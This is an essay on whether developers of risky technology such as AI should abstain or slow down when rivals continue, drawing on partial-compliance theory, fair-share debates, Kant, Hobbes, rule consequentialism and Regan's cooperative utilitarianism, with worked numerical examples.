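# Abstaining from or slowing risky technology when others will not: the ethics and the evidence

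## Ideal and non-ideal judgement about dangerous technology

The ethics of technological restraint concerns whether people who could develop a risky technology should hold back, and how the answer changes when others will not. The problem has come up in nuclear physics, biology and, most recently, artificial intelligence. It is hardest for a developer who believes that people in a wiser world would not be building the technology yet, but that others in the actual world will build it anyway.

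In *Claude's constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company says AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history. It calls its decision to build AI "a calculated bet", reasoning that powerful AI may be coming regardless. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be restraining AI development considerably.

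One can consistently believe that a wiser world would wait and that others will go ahead whatever one does. It is less safe than it looks to infer from the first belief that one has a reason to stop, or from the second that stopping is pointless.

### Abstention and slowdown

Abstention is an actor's decision not to develop a technology, or not to take a particular step in developing it. Abstention is partial when some actors able to develop the technology abstain while others continue. A slowdown is a fall in the rate at which a whole field advances, whatever the cause.

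An actor's abstention and a slowdown across the field can each occur without the other. A laboratory two years behind the leader can close without changing when someone first builds the technology, and its staff may even go to work for the leader. A shortage of specialised chips can slow every laboratory even if none has decided to hold back.

Carlsmith describes two ways a single developer can restrain itself. In "burning a lead", a developer that is ahead uses some of its advantage for safety work and still does not fall behind. In "dropping out of the race", it slows or stops even though others will pass it. As a made-up example, suppose the leader is nine months ahead and its rival's pace does not depend on what the leader does. If the leader pauses for six months, the next milestone arrives six months late and the leader still reaches it first. If the leader stops for good, the milestone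 is delayed by only three more months, the rival reaches it first, and the leader no longer has any say in how the technology gets built. As Carlsmith notes, whoever stays in the race still poses the risk that the abstainer wanted to avoid, although a developer that drops out can still do safety research and give it away.

Carlsmith lists several motives a developer might have for dropping out. It may think the risks of pressing on are too high. It may refuse to be the one who destroys humanity, even if somebody else is going to do it. It may hope to ease the pressure on others a little, or it may want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow, without expecting them to. Easing the pressure works only if others respond, but the refusal to be the one who destroys humanity would still apply even if the developer knew the field had carried on at the same speed.

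### Strict and partial compliance

The vocabulary for situations like this comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles would govern a perfectly just society. He assumed that everyone does what justice demands of them, which he called strict compliance, and that natural and historical conditions are good enough for a just society to be possible (Valentini 2012, *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*). Reasoning that keeps both assumptions is ideal theory, and reasoning that drops either is non-ideal theory. Within non-ideal theory, philosophers most often discuss partial compliance, where some people follow a norm and others do not. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* gives the ethics of war as a familiar example, since its rules for a state under attack are meant for cases where that state obeys them and the attacker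 does not.

Berg (2015), in *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, reconstructs Rawls's division between two reasons a world can fall short of the ideal. One is deliberate injustice, such as racism or greed, for which somebody is to blame. The other is unfavourable conditions, such as scarce natural resources or a natural disaster, for which nobody is to blame. Both occur in technology. A firm that hides alarming test results commits a deliberate injustice. The lack of a reliable way to check whether a foreign laboratory has stopped work is an unfavourable condition. So is the absence of any body that can regulate states as a national government regulates companies, which Carlsmith regards as a main reason why international restraint is harder than domestic restraint.

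Some of the most important cases are hard to classify as either wrongdoing or bad luck, such as a rival who goes ahead because he sincerely believes the technology is safe. Kugelberg and Stemplowska observe that "noncompliance" can mean only wrongful conduct, or any conduct, however innocent, that falls below the standard. Berg also finds the border between Rawls's two categories fuzzy. The label matters for deciding how to respond to the rival, since one reasons with an honest dissenter and may want to penalise a cheat. It matters less for predicting what he will do, since he builds the technology either way.

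Kugelberg and Stemplowska also distinguish between asking what people who intend to comply should do, given that others will not, and asking what rules to make for people who are all prone to fall short. A developer deciding whether to stop naturally asks the first question, and so assumes that it is the one conscientious party among reckless ones, but a legislator has no reason to share that assumption.

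### Whether non-ideal reasoning needs an ideal

Rawls gives a reason for a developer to think about the wiser world even if it is out of reach. He argued that the task of non-ideal reasoning is to work out how to move toward a just society, usually by gradual steps, and that this requires somebody to have first described that society, at least in outline.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can compare options without knowing which would be ideal. Nobody needs to know that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world to compare a Dalí with a Picasso. In the same way, people can see without a picture of perfect justice that a society without racial discrimination is more just than an otherwise identical society with it. Sen added that knowing the ideal would not be enough to rank the options, because we would still need a way to measure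 how far each one is from it. Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights* summarises his view as allowing an incomplete ranking, in which we can answer some questions about which arrangement is more just but not all of them. A developer who followed Sen would compare the options it actually has (build fast, build slowly, stop and publish safety research, or stop altogether) instead of asking what a wiser world would do.

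In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), A. John Simmons defended Rawls using another of Sen's comparisons, between mountains. He granted that we can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing the tallest on Earth. But someone who wants to reach the highest peak has to care whether the nearer peaks lie on a route to it, and the taller of two nearby peaks may be a dead end. Suppose that building carefully carries a little less risk this year than leaving the field to a careless rival. Building is then the better of the two options taken alone, but if it also draws in investors and convinces a foreign government that it must catch up, it may make an agreement to wait less likely.

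*Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Barrett 2026) distinguishes using an ideal as a benchmark for comparing societies from using it as a target for long-term reform. This resolves part of the disagreement, because Sen's example of the paintings challenges the need for a benchmark, while Simmons's example of the mountains concerns a target. Valentini also concludes that both sides have a point.

Simmons's climber has to be able to see the peak and the way up, which remains a worry because long-range forecasts of politics and technology are poor. It is unwise to give up a fairly certain gain today for a route that may not exist. Berg responds by weakening the requirement. People can agree on particular features of the ideal without agreeing on the theory behind them, and revise their picture of it as they go. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), an essay on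 the blog Crooked Timber, also rejects Sen's claim that ideal theory is redundant, but agrees with him that theorists should now give priority to practical improvements.

A developer of dangerous technology seems to need only a very incomplete ideal. It needs a rough view of whether everyone would be better off if everyone waited, and of whether its own next step makes it easier or harder to get everyone to wait, but it doesn't need a theory of the perfect society. Kugelberg and Stemplowska defend roughly this position. They argue that a sound theory of partial compliance must at some point consider what would happen if everyone followed a given requirement, because it is possible that everyone will.

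Knowing the ideal can also mislead. Kugelberg and Stemplowska take an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Pill A cures a patient's pain but causes nausea that is worse than the pain, and pill B stops the nausea. If pill B runs out, the patient should not take pill A on the ground that this comes closest to the ideal treatment. The general result, which economists call the theorem of the second best, is that when one part of the best arrangement is unavailable, the remaining parts may no longer be worth having. Likewise, even if it would be best for every developer to abstain, one developer abstaining alone might make things worse. The theorem does not show that abstaining alone is a mistake, but it does show that the claim "in a good world nobody would build this" is not enough to establish "I should not build it".

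The opposite mistake is to let other people's bad behaviour set the standard. Valentini imagines rich people who in justice ought to give away 60 per cent of their income. A theorist who takes their selfishness as given might recommend 1 per cent, as the most they are likely to accept. That may be sensible advice, but anyone who mistakes it for all that justice demands will underestimate how much wrong is being done. A developer that is slightly more careful than its worst competitor is in a similar position to a rich person who gives 1 per cent. In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) grants that a ranking from less to more just is enough for practical choices, and asks whether it also matters if anything is just at all. It probably matters to the people the technology puts at risk, because even a developer's least bad option may give them good reason to complain.

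### Who can withhold what

People and firms can withhold only what they have. A researcher can withhold labour, ideas and results by refusing a project, resigning or declining to publish, but this does not prevent the employer from hiring a replacement. A firm can withhold money, equipment and whatever it has already built, either by delaying the next stage of development or by finishing a product and not releasing it.

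A state can withhold public funding, permits and exports, and it can make others stop, at least inside its borders. Carlsmith wants governments to make it illegal for AI companies to proceed with a project until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He compares the safety cases these companies would have to make with those already required for nuclear power and commercial flight. Some states also have influence abroad. Frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith sees as a source of leverage.

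Whether restraint is collective or partial depends on whether one looks within a country or across countries. When a state halts a line of research by law, all the firms in the country hold back together, and none loses ground to a domestic rival. Internationally, the same law is partial abstention, because one country holds back while others continue.

### Joint duty, individual duty and blame

The question "Should they be building this?" can be about what everyone should do together, what one actor should do, or who is to blame. Two laboratories, one careful and one careless, might be working toward the same dangerous product. If waiting five years would let both learn how to make it safe, then together they ought to wait. But whether the careful laboratory ought to wait alone also depends on what the careless one will do, whether the careful one can influence it, and whether some acts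 are wrong whatever others do.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska report a view, held by Estlund among others, that a group can violate a requirement that applies to it as a group even though no member has violated a requirement of their own. Two laboratories that each correctly judged that stopping alone would achieve nothing might be an example. In more ordinary collective failures, such as Kugelberg and Stemplowska's example of rivers full of sewage, many people have acted wrongly, but it takes effort to find out who did what. A developer that cites competition as its excuse is in effect claiming that the group has failed without any member being at fault. An outsider may reasonably suspect that the developer has itself acted wrongly.

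Blame has to be judged separately, because people act on limited evidence. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished what a person ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given the evidence. Kugelberg and Stemplowska apply this distinction to officials who conduct an impeccable trial and still imprison an innocent person. The officials may have failed in their duty relative to the facts but fulfilled it relative to the evidence. A laboratory director who stopped work for good reasons, and so let someone worse take the lead, could be in the same position. A director who ignored the warnings is blameworthy even if, by luck, nobody was hurt.

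### Duty, effect and time

Three questions follow. The first is what an actor owes when others do not do their part. The second is whether abstention by a few slows the field or makes later restraint by others more likely. The third is whether people use a delay to reduce the danger or merely face it later.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Berg points out that some duties in a non-ideal world do nothing to bring the ideal nearer. We may owe relief to very poor people whether or not it helps to end the structural causes of poverty. Similarly, a researcher might have a duty to refuse certain work even if refusing does not delay the technology. A large effect does not create a duty by itself either, since the actor who could slow the field most may have to make an unreasonable sacrifice to do so.

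Even a real slowdown can be worth very little. Carlsmith argues that restraint is hard to design partly because it must leave room for the safety research that the delay is meant to allow. After a ten-year halt that also forbade that research, the builders might know hardly more about making the technology safe than they did at the start.

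## What one owes when others do not do their share

Ten children are drowning in a pond while ten adults stand on the shore. Each adult could save all ten children, but a fair division of the work would give each adult one child. Then nine of the adults walk away. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain, philosophers use this case, which comes from Peter Singer, to ask whether other people's failures change what a conscientious person has to do. In *Taking up the slack?*, Miller (2013) describes the general problem, in which several agents could avert a harm by acting together, each knows its fair share, and some shirk. Miller's examples include rescues and poverty relief, but also fishing quotas and targets for cutting greenhouse gases, where doing one's share means holding back.

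The tenth adult's duty might grow to ten children or stay at one. It might disappear in versions of the case where one person alone can achieve nothing.

### Taking up the slack

*Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* summarises Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. The principle includes no condition about what other people do. Singer considered the objection that if every affluent person gave a few pounds to famine relief, nobody would have to give more. According to Finley's *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023), Singer replied that it is unfortunate that others give nothing, but that giving more than £5 would still prevent more suffering. Children drowning in a pond need rescue just as much when other adults choose to leave as when something stops those adults from reaching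 them.

One can agree with Singer about the pond without accepting his very demanding principle. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One’s Fair Share*, defends a duty to take up the slack only where people are in dire need and the burden on the helper is reasonable. Within those limits, she puts solving the problem ahead of sharing the work fairly. Her best argument is that duties to give aid already respond to wrongdoing. Bystanders may not ignore orphaned children just because their parents were murdered rather than killed in a natural disaster. If murder can create duties for innocent people, it is hard to see why other people's failure to do their share cannot.

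The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that such a duty would encourage shirking, since anyone tempted to hold back could count on more conscientious people to make up the difference. Finley replies that "expecting" others to help can mean predicting that they will or holding that they must. We may predict that conscientious people will cover for a shirker, but he still has to do his own share. This shows that the duty does not excuse shirking, but Finley leaves open whether it would cause more of it.

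### A fair share and no more

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, objects to the unfairness of asking people to cover for shirkers, not to the size of the demand as such. He thinks of beneficence as a project shared by everyone able to help. Each person owes a fair share, which is what they would have to do if everyone complied, so it does not grow when others drop out.

Miller reaches a similar conclusion by asking who is responsible. The nine adults who left are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree, and the failure is theirs. Maltais's *Failing international climate politics and the fairness of going first* explains Miller's concern that shirkers could otherwise shift their duties of justice onto people who have already done their part.

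Both philosophers leave room for expecting the tenth adult to save more than one child. Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that Murphy allows exceptions in some special emergencies, and that Miller recognises a humanitarian obligation to do more. Miller thinks nobody may force the tenth adult to give this extra help, because justice does not require it, while Stemplowska thinks others may.

Stemplowska's main objection, which she credits to Victor Tadros, reverses the pond case by supposing that one adult quickly saves all ten children without sacrificing anything. If everyone's share was fixed at the start, the other nine adults still have a duty to save a child each, although no children are left in the water. Answering that the duty lapses because nobody can fulfil it any more would concede that what a person has to do depends on what remains to be done, and therefore on how others have acted.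 It is also unclear when to fix the shares if the adults arrive at the pond twenty seconds apart. Berg likewise finds the fair-share view "plagued by counterexamples", and argues that some non-consequentialist theories can require people to do more when others do less and still not be extremely demanding.

One can accept that the tenth adult is treated unfairly and still deny that this is a reason to leave children in the water. Finley argues that people who "dump" their burdens wrong both those they fail to rescue and those who have to do the extra work. Finley agrees with Anja Karnein that this unfairness does not weaken the duty to take up the slack, though it may affect what the shirkers owe in compensation. Keith Horton gives the unfairness more weight, suggesting that it counts for more as the slack grows and that it helps to limit the duty past a certain level of sacrifice. Both positions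 seem better than fixing the shares in advance, because under both the children still have a claim to be rescued when the other nine adults leave.

### When doing one's share achieves nothing

Kugelberg and Stemplowska mention a version of the pond case in which rescuing even one child takes all ten adults. If nine have left, the tenth cannot help anyone by going in.

Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, discusses the case of John, a British shopkeeper who comes to believe that his country is unjust to the poor. His fair share of the effort to reform it would take money he needs to refurbish his shop. Reform requires a critical mass of supporters, but most of his fellow citizens will do nothing, so John can be virtually certain that his contribution would be wasted. Valentini concludes that it would be "both inefficient and unfair" to hold him to his share.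 A fishing fleet that keeps to its quota while all the others ignore theirs is in the same position. It catches less, the other fleets take the fish it left, and the stock collapses anyway.

Valentini accepts the uncomfortable consequence that justice demands less of people the more widespread the shirking is. The excuse can also sustain itself, since everyone may be waiting because they expect everyone else to wait. Valentini therefore limits it. Doubt alone about whether one's contribution will help does not cancel the duty, and people should normally signal that they are willing to do their part. Someone who helped cause the injustice may have to act even without hope of success, to express regret. And because the money John saves makes him better off, he ought to give more to charity.

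### From giving aid to holding back

The tenth adult has to do something for the children, whereas a developer who abstains has to refrain from doing something. Murphy treats these cases differently, holding that beneficence is a collective duty but that each individual has a duty not to harm others, so nobody has a fair share of permitted harm. A developer that has done its part in some collective effort cannot use that to defend a risky project that wrongs the people it endangers.

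What others do can change what a duty of restraint requires, as Stemplowska's example of a poisoned glass shows. Normally I may pass a glass of water to a thirsty person, but not if I have seen you poison it. My duty not to harm the drinker is the same as before, but your wrongdoing has changed what I have to do to fulfil it. Similarly, a quantity of risky work may be harmless until others add theirs.

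Most of the philosophical work on duties to hold back when others don't is about climate change. Schwenkenbecher, in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, treats the shortfall in emission cuts as a problem of partial compliance. The Dialogue Earth commentary *Why China and the US should stop talking about each other's emissions* argues that a country has to bring its emissions down to its fair level whatever other countries do. Simon Caney goes further and, as Maltais reports, thinks that the most advantaged should make up for some of the others' failures, since the alternatives are to burden the poor or to let future people suffer serious harm. These two claims are compatible, because a country can have a duty to reach its fair level whatever others do and a further duty to go below it if others stay above theirs.

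A developer can make up for others' lack of restraint by cutting its own risky work, but only until it has none left to cut. The pond case has no parallel limit, because a strong swimmer can save ten children instead of one.

### Ten developers and a safe total

Suppose ten developers can safely do 100 units of risky work in total, so a fair share is 10 units each, but some do 20. The table shows how much each of the others can do while keeping the total at 100.

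| Developers doing 20 units | Their combined work | Safe amount for each of the others | Cut from a fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8.9 | 11% |
| 2 | 40 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 60 | 5.7 | 43% |
| 4 | 80 | 3.3 | 67% |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 120 | no safe amount | not possible |

With two overusers, the other eight can keep everyone safe by cutting to 7.5 units each. If they stay at 10, the total is 120, and they account for 80 of it. So unlike an adult who saves one child and leaves, they are helping to create the danger, even if a defender of fair shares might say that they have done all that anyone can demand of them. Using 10 units each was safe only if the others also kept to 10. The case for cutting is therefore stronger than the case for taking up slack in the pond. Government enforcement of the cut is also easier to justify, since governments ordinarily stop people from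 endangering others.

The eight still depend on one another. If one developer cuts to 7.5 and the other seven stay at 10, the total falls only to 117.5. If one stays at 10, the other seven must cut to about 7.1 to make up for it. A developer willing to cut therefore has good reason to find out first what the other seven will do.

If six developers do 20 units each, the total is 120 before the remaining four do anything. Each of the six might say that their own overuse did not make the difference between safety and danger, because the total would still have been 110 if they alone had cut back to 10 and the four had stopped completely. Finley discusses a rescue with the same structure. Six children are drowning, and each of three swimmers can save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, and the others, Smith and Jones, save none. Jones points out that if he alone had helped,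 the first swimmer would still have had to save three. Finley replies, drawing on Alvin Goldman's work on voting, that someone can contribute to an outcome by pushing toward it, even without being decisive. Smith and Jones each pushed toward overburdening the first swimmer, and both are to blame if they had no excuse. By the same reasoning, the overuse of the other five does not excuse any of the six developers.

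### Sharp thresholds and graded harm

What the remaining four should do depends on how the harm is related to the total. Suppose first that nothing bad happens up to 100 units and that a catastrophe is certain above 100. The four then cannot protect anyone by cutting, and any duty to cut that rests on preventing this catastrophe lapses. (They might have other reasons to stop, such as not wanting to take part in a wrong, or following the rule they would want everyone to follow.)

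The four still have other duties. They should make it known that they would cut if it would help, because if two of the other six resumed doing their share, the resulting six careful developers could restore safety by doing 3.3 units each. Hohl and Roser (2011), in *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, argue that even if further emission cuts were ineffective, countries could make up the shortfall in other ways. A developer might pay for defences, or for research on making the technology safer. If Valentini is right about John, developers that keep the income from their 10 units owe more of this kind of help than developers that gave it up.

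People rarely know exactly where a threshold lies. Suppose the threshold for catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units. If the four carry on at 10 units each, the total is 160 and the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. If all four stop, the total is 120 and the chance is 20 per cent. Even one developer stopping alone lowers the chance by ten percentage points, provided that the others do not expand to make up the difference. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore restores most of the reason for restraint. To call its own restraint pointless, a developer would have to know much more about the danger than developers usually do.

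Harm can also grow with every unit, as when each experiment carries its own chance of an accident. If every unit adds the same expected harm, a developer prevents as much harm by giving up a unit when six others are overusing as when none are, so its reason to cut back is equally strong in both cases. If each unit does more damage than the one before, perhaps because several accidents at once would overwhelm the emergency services, overuse by others strengthens that reason. If the first few units do most of the damage, overuse by others weakens it, since a second publication of a dangerous recipe, for example, may add little to the first. Whether a duty to hold back gets stronger, weaker or stays the same when others defect is therefore partly an empirical question about the technology.

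### Unfair burdens and self-defeating ones

A developer asked to cut to 7.5 units may object that this is unfair or that it will not work. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* treats these objections separately in the case of climate change. Hohl and Roser grant that it is unfair for some countries to step in for others, but do not think this settles whether they should. They reply that those who call the extra cuts ineffective have not made the empirical case for that claim.

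The difference matters for the eight careful developers. If they cut to 7.5 units each and the two overusers stay at 20, the eight lose a quarter of their work through no fault of their own, but the public is safe. They have a complaint against the two, and perhaps a claim to compensation, but the cut has achieved its purpose. Suppose instead that the customers they turn away go to the two overusers, who use the extra revenue to grow from 20 units to 30 each. Each group then does 60 units, and the total is 120, the same as if nobody had cut. The least careful developers now do half of the work instead of a third. In that case the cut fails to protect the public, and the eight no longer have a reason to bear it.

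The loss of market share that firms often cite is a burden of this self-defeating kind only if the firm would have used its strength to make the technology safer, or if its customers' money helps a more reckless firm grow. A firm that would have spent the money on another risky product has suffered at most an unfair loss. Even where the argument from market share is sound, it may rule out a cut to 7.5 units but not a cut to 9. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of the argument, since a firm that wants to grow will easily persuade itself that the world needs it to be large. They can check how the firm has used its influence so far.

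Some sacrifices are worth making even if they achieve little at first. Maltais argues that economically powerful states should cut emissions before others do, to show that this is compatible with prosperity, even though they can expect little in return in the near term. He regards this as a start-up cost of cooperation, separate from the burdens that states would share under a working agreement. Similarly, one can ask who should set up a tax system before asking what each person should pay under it. The states best placed to lead can divide the start-up cost fairly among themselves, and none of them has to carry on alone until the problem is solved.

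Maltais also explains why it was easier to lead on protecting the ozone layer. A few countries and large companies produced most of the harmful emissions, cheap substitutes turned out to be available, and the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. A developer considering going first should ask how many of these advantages it has and decide in advance how long it will wait for others to follow.

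## Rules that work only if most people follow them

A developer that stops alone may say that it is following the rule it would want everyone to follow, even though it knows the others will not. This is universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone in the same position did it. Universalization explains why people should not evade taxes or jump queues, even when one person's act does too little damage to notice. But it seems to be a terrible guide for a country with hostile neighbours. If every country abolished its army, there would be no more wars, so a country following this reasoning would abolish its own. Any neighbour that had kept its army could then invade.

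### Kant's test and the disarmed country

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law tells people to act only on a maxim that they could also will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an act, which is roughly what one does and for what purpose. On Korsgaard's reading in *The Right to Lie* (1986), an action fails the test if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. Borrowing money on a false promise fails because lenders would soon stop believing anybody's promises. The borrower's trick works only because most people do not use it, so he is making an exception of himself. Skipping safety tests to get ahead of rival firms fails in the same way, because no firm would get ahead if all of them skipped the tests.

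On this reading, Kant's test does not require a country to disarm alone, because a defensive army can still deter invaders if every country has one. The demand to disarm comes from a looser test, under which people should do whatever would be best if everyone did it. Kant comes closer to this looser test in his ideal of the Kingdom of Ends, a community in which people never use force or deception on one another. According to Korsgaard, Kant thought that we should always act as if we lived in such a community, even if the results are disastrous. Yet he did not expect nations to be pacifists and fall victim to their enemies. He drew up laws of war under which the long-term goal of peace guides nations' conduct even while they fight.

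The result of either test depends on how one describes the act. A developer might act on the maxim "build it first, because the others are less careful". If every developer believes that it is the careful one and acts on this maxim, they will all race, and the one that really is careful will have no better chance of winning than the others, so the maxim defeats its own purpose. "Work on it only as long as others do" is harder to fault, but developers could all follow it whether they had all stopped or were all still working.

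### Hobbes on safety

Thomas Hobbes had offered a way out of the disarmament problem more than a century before Kant. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that the laws of nature, which include seeking peace and keeping agreements, always bind in conscience, meaning that everyone must want them to take effect, but bind in action only where people can follow them safely. Someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself prey to others, and Hobbes thought that laws meant to preserve people's lives could not require that. He added that anyone who is well assured that others will obey, and still does not obey himself, is seeking war.

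A country may keep its army while its neighbours keep theirs, but it must want mutual disarmament and accept it when it becomes safe. If the country obstructs every attempt at inspection, we can doubt that it feels any moral obligation to disarm. The same goes for a firm that says it would gladly slow down if others did, but lobbies against any rule that would make them slow down.

Hobbes's excuse is fairly narrow. It covers people who would be ruined by acting well, so a company that would lose some profit can't invoke it the way a country that would lose a war could. It also leaves each party to judge its own safety. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign strong enough to make obedience safe for everyone. Citizens of a state have such a sovereign, but there is no equivalent authority over states.

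### Korsgaard's two levels

Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is in the house. Korsgaard argues that the Formula of Universal Law permits this lie. She reasons that a murderer who hopes to get an answer must assume that whoever opens the door does not know he is a murderer, so the lie would still deceive him if everyone lied to murderers. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues instead that the formula commits Kant to forbidding the lie.

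Kant's Formula of Humanity, which tells people never to treat others merely as means, is stricter than his Formula of Universal Law. It rules out every lie, since nobody can agree to a deception without knowing about it. Korsgaard proposes using the two at different levels. The Formula of Humanity is the ideal for ordinary life. When people are dealing with evil, it becomes a goal to work toward, and they should depart from it if following it would make them a tool of evil. The Formula of Universal Law is the minimum. However bad things are, nobody may do what others in the same circumstances could not also do.

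The ideal still guides those who depart from it, since they should choose the least objectionable means and regret having to use them. They also need a positive reason to depart from it. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to conduct a survey in order to find people to give money to. Because he is deceiving people, anyone who sees through him may lie to him, but greed for the money is not a moral reason to do so. The person facing the murderer does have moral reasons to lie, namely a duty to help the victim and the self-respect not to let a killer exploit their honesty. Similarly, a developer whose rivals have broken a norm still has to show what good its own breach would do.

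The permission also has limits. Korsgaard allows people to resist deception and coercion because these methods are wrong, but she denies that we may lie to others or use force on them just because we think their purposes are bad. A rival that openly builds a dangerous technology and sincerely believes it is safe is not deceiving anyone. If exposing people to a risk they never accepted counts as coercion, then a developer that responds by building the same technology is coercing them too.

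### Choosing rules for a world that will not all accept them

Rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules that would have the best consequences. If they assumed that everyone would obey, they would choose a code with no rules for dealing with criminals, and it might well require total disarmament. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, defend Brad Hooker's solution. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected results if about 90 per cent of people in each new generation internalized it, taking into account the burden of teaching it. Hooker wanted a figure close enough to 100 per cent for the rules to be rules for everyone, but low enough to bring out the problem of noncompliance. Unconditional disarmament does badly on this test because the remaining tenth could stay armed and conquer everyone else.

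Hooker thinks this code would require people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules to do so, but would limit how much they must sacrifice over a lifetime. To discourage free riding, it would not require anyone to show kindness or self-denying restraint toward people who refuse to reciprocate. A firm may therefore owe no restraint to a reckless competitor, but this does not justify copying that competitor, because the people a dangerous technology puts at risk are mostly bystanders who have not refused to reciprocate.

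Michael Ridge objects that 90 per cent is arbitrary, and that rules chosen for that level may not suit a society in which only 60 per cent accept them. He would choose the code with the highest expected value averaged over every possible level of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher reply that one extreme result can dominate the average. In their example, code A scores 100 at every level, while code B scores −10 when 1 or 50 per cent of people accept it and 323 when everyone does. Code B has the higher average, 101, although it is much worse in two of the three cases. Unconditional disarmament might have the highest average for the same reason, because the value of universal peace could outweigh its terrible results at every lower level.

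Timothy Miller (2016) proposes calculating what share of people would accept a code, instead of stipulating it, and letting that share vary. This seems sensible for dangerous technology, since the people who would profit from breaking a rule are probably the least likely to accept it. *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* (2018) objects that the calculation only moves the problem elsewhere.

A rule can allow for partial acceptance by requiring restraint only if most others show it, but everyone can follow such a rule and still produce a bad outcome. Smith gives an example in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*. Three factories stand on a river, which stays healthy as long as no more than one of them discharges its waste. They can burn the waste instead, at a higher cost. The rule tells each owner to burn waste if exactly one of the other two is discharging, and otherwise to discharge. If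 all three discharge, each is obeying the rule, and no owner could save the river by switching to burning alone. If one discharges and two burn, all three are also obeying the rule, and the river stays healthy. Smith concludes that the rule has no definite expected value even if everyone follows it, so rule consequentialists cannot rank it against other rules. Similarly, every firm in an industry may race because the others are racing, without any of them breaking a conditional rule of this kind.

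### Cooperating with whoever else is cooperating

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, illustrates this problem with two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10 units, if neither pushes it is worth 6, and if only one pushes it is worth nothing. If neither pushes, both have followed the rule of doing what is best given what others do, yet the result is 4 units worse than if both had pushed. But under a rule of doing what would be best for everyone to do, Whiff must push even when he knows that Poof will not, which reduces the result from 6 units to nothing.

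Regan's alternative is to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. Each person who is ready to take part finds out who else is willing and well enough informed to join in, and how everyone else will behave. He then works out the best plan for the willing group, given the behaviour of the rest, and does his part in it. If nobody else is willing, he does the best he can alone. Peaceful countries following this procedure would disarm toward one another but keep the forces they needed against an aggressor. If the owners of the three factories were all willing, they would agree that two of them should burn their waste.

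Universalization can also lead to too much restraint, even among well-meaning people. In one of Regan's examples, people have 1,000 chances a year to take a short cut across a lawn, and the best number of crossings is 100. If everyone asks "what if everyone did that?", they will all stay off the grass and lose 100 worthwhile short cuts. Willing people can do better by sharing the crossings, for instance by each crossing one time in ten. If 500 selfish people are going to cross anyway, and 500 crossings do all the possible damage, the others do not protect the lawn by staying off it.

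It is hard to find out who is willing to cooperate. If Poof wants to cooperate but wrongly thinks that Whiff is selfish, he will not push, and then Whiff's best choice is not to push either. Similarly, two laboratories that would both gladly stop may carry on for years because one misjudges the other. Regan requires people to identify their fellow cooperators correctly, so a developer that has never asked its rivals whether they would stop can hardly claim to have followed his theory.

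### Alexander's three formulations

The blogger Scott Alexander takes up the same problem in *What Deontological Bars?*, prompted by a dispute among people who worry about AI. Some of them work with the least irresponsible AI companies, hoping these will win the race and do a better job than their competitors. Others want to pause or ban AI research. Each side worries a little that the other is breaking a "deontological bar", a rule that one may not break even for a good cause. Helping a company whose product has an 80 per cent chance of ending the world, because a rival's has a 90 per cent chance, can look like endorsing evil. Mass campaigning against AI has its own problems, such as dubious allies, vapid slogans and violent people who may join.

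Alexander starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Killing a very bad leader might save thousands of lives, but for every leader there is some gun owner who believes this, and far more people think they can foresee the consequences of an assassination than really can. Even someone who is right about the consequences should refuse, because the only stable arrangement is one where everybody refuses.

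Alexander's first formulation is to act as if your maxim would become a general law. This rightly forbids assassination, but it also implies that Ukraine should abolish its army. He therefore tries a second formulation, which is not to be the first to defect from a norm that generally functions. Ukraine can now keep its army, since its neighbours have theirs, although the first country to raise an army in a disarmed world would be doing wrong. Assassination is still forbidden, because it is rare and usually punished. But the second formulation also allows Alexander to exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog to attract donations, since the norm against mild online misinformation clearly isn't functioning. He thinks a good theory should forbid this.

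So he arrives at a third rule, that one should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has failed in a way that leaves one cooperating while one's enemy defects. This exception would apply to a disarmed Ukraine but not to a truthful blogger, because other bloggers' exaggerations are not aimed at him and do not doom him to lose.

The table applies each formulation to the main cases.

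| Case | Follow what you would make a general law | Do not defect first from a functioning norm | Do not defect unless an enemy is defecting against you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine keeps its army | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Assassinating an elected leader | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Misinformation for a good cause | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Supporting the least irresponsible AI company | Depends on the alternative | Allowed | Disputed |
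| Working as a slightly less brutal camp guard | Forbidden | Allowed | Disputed |

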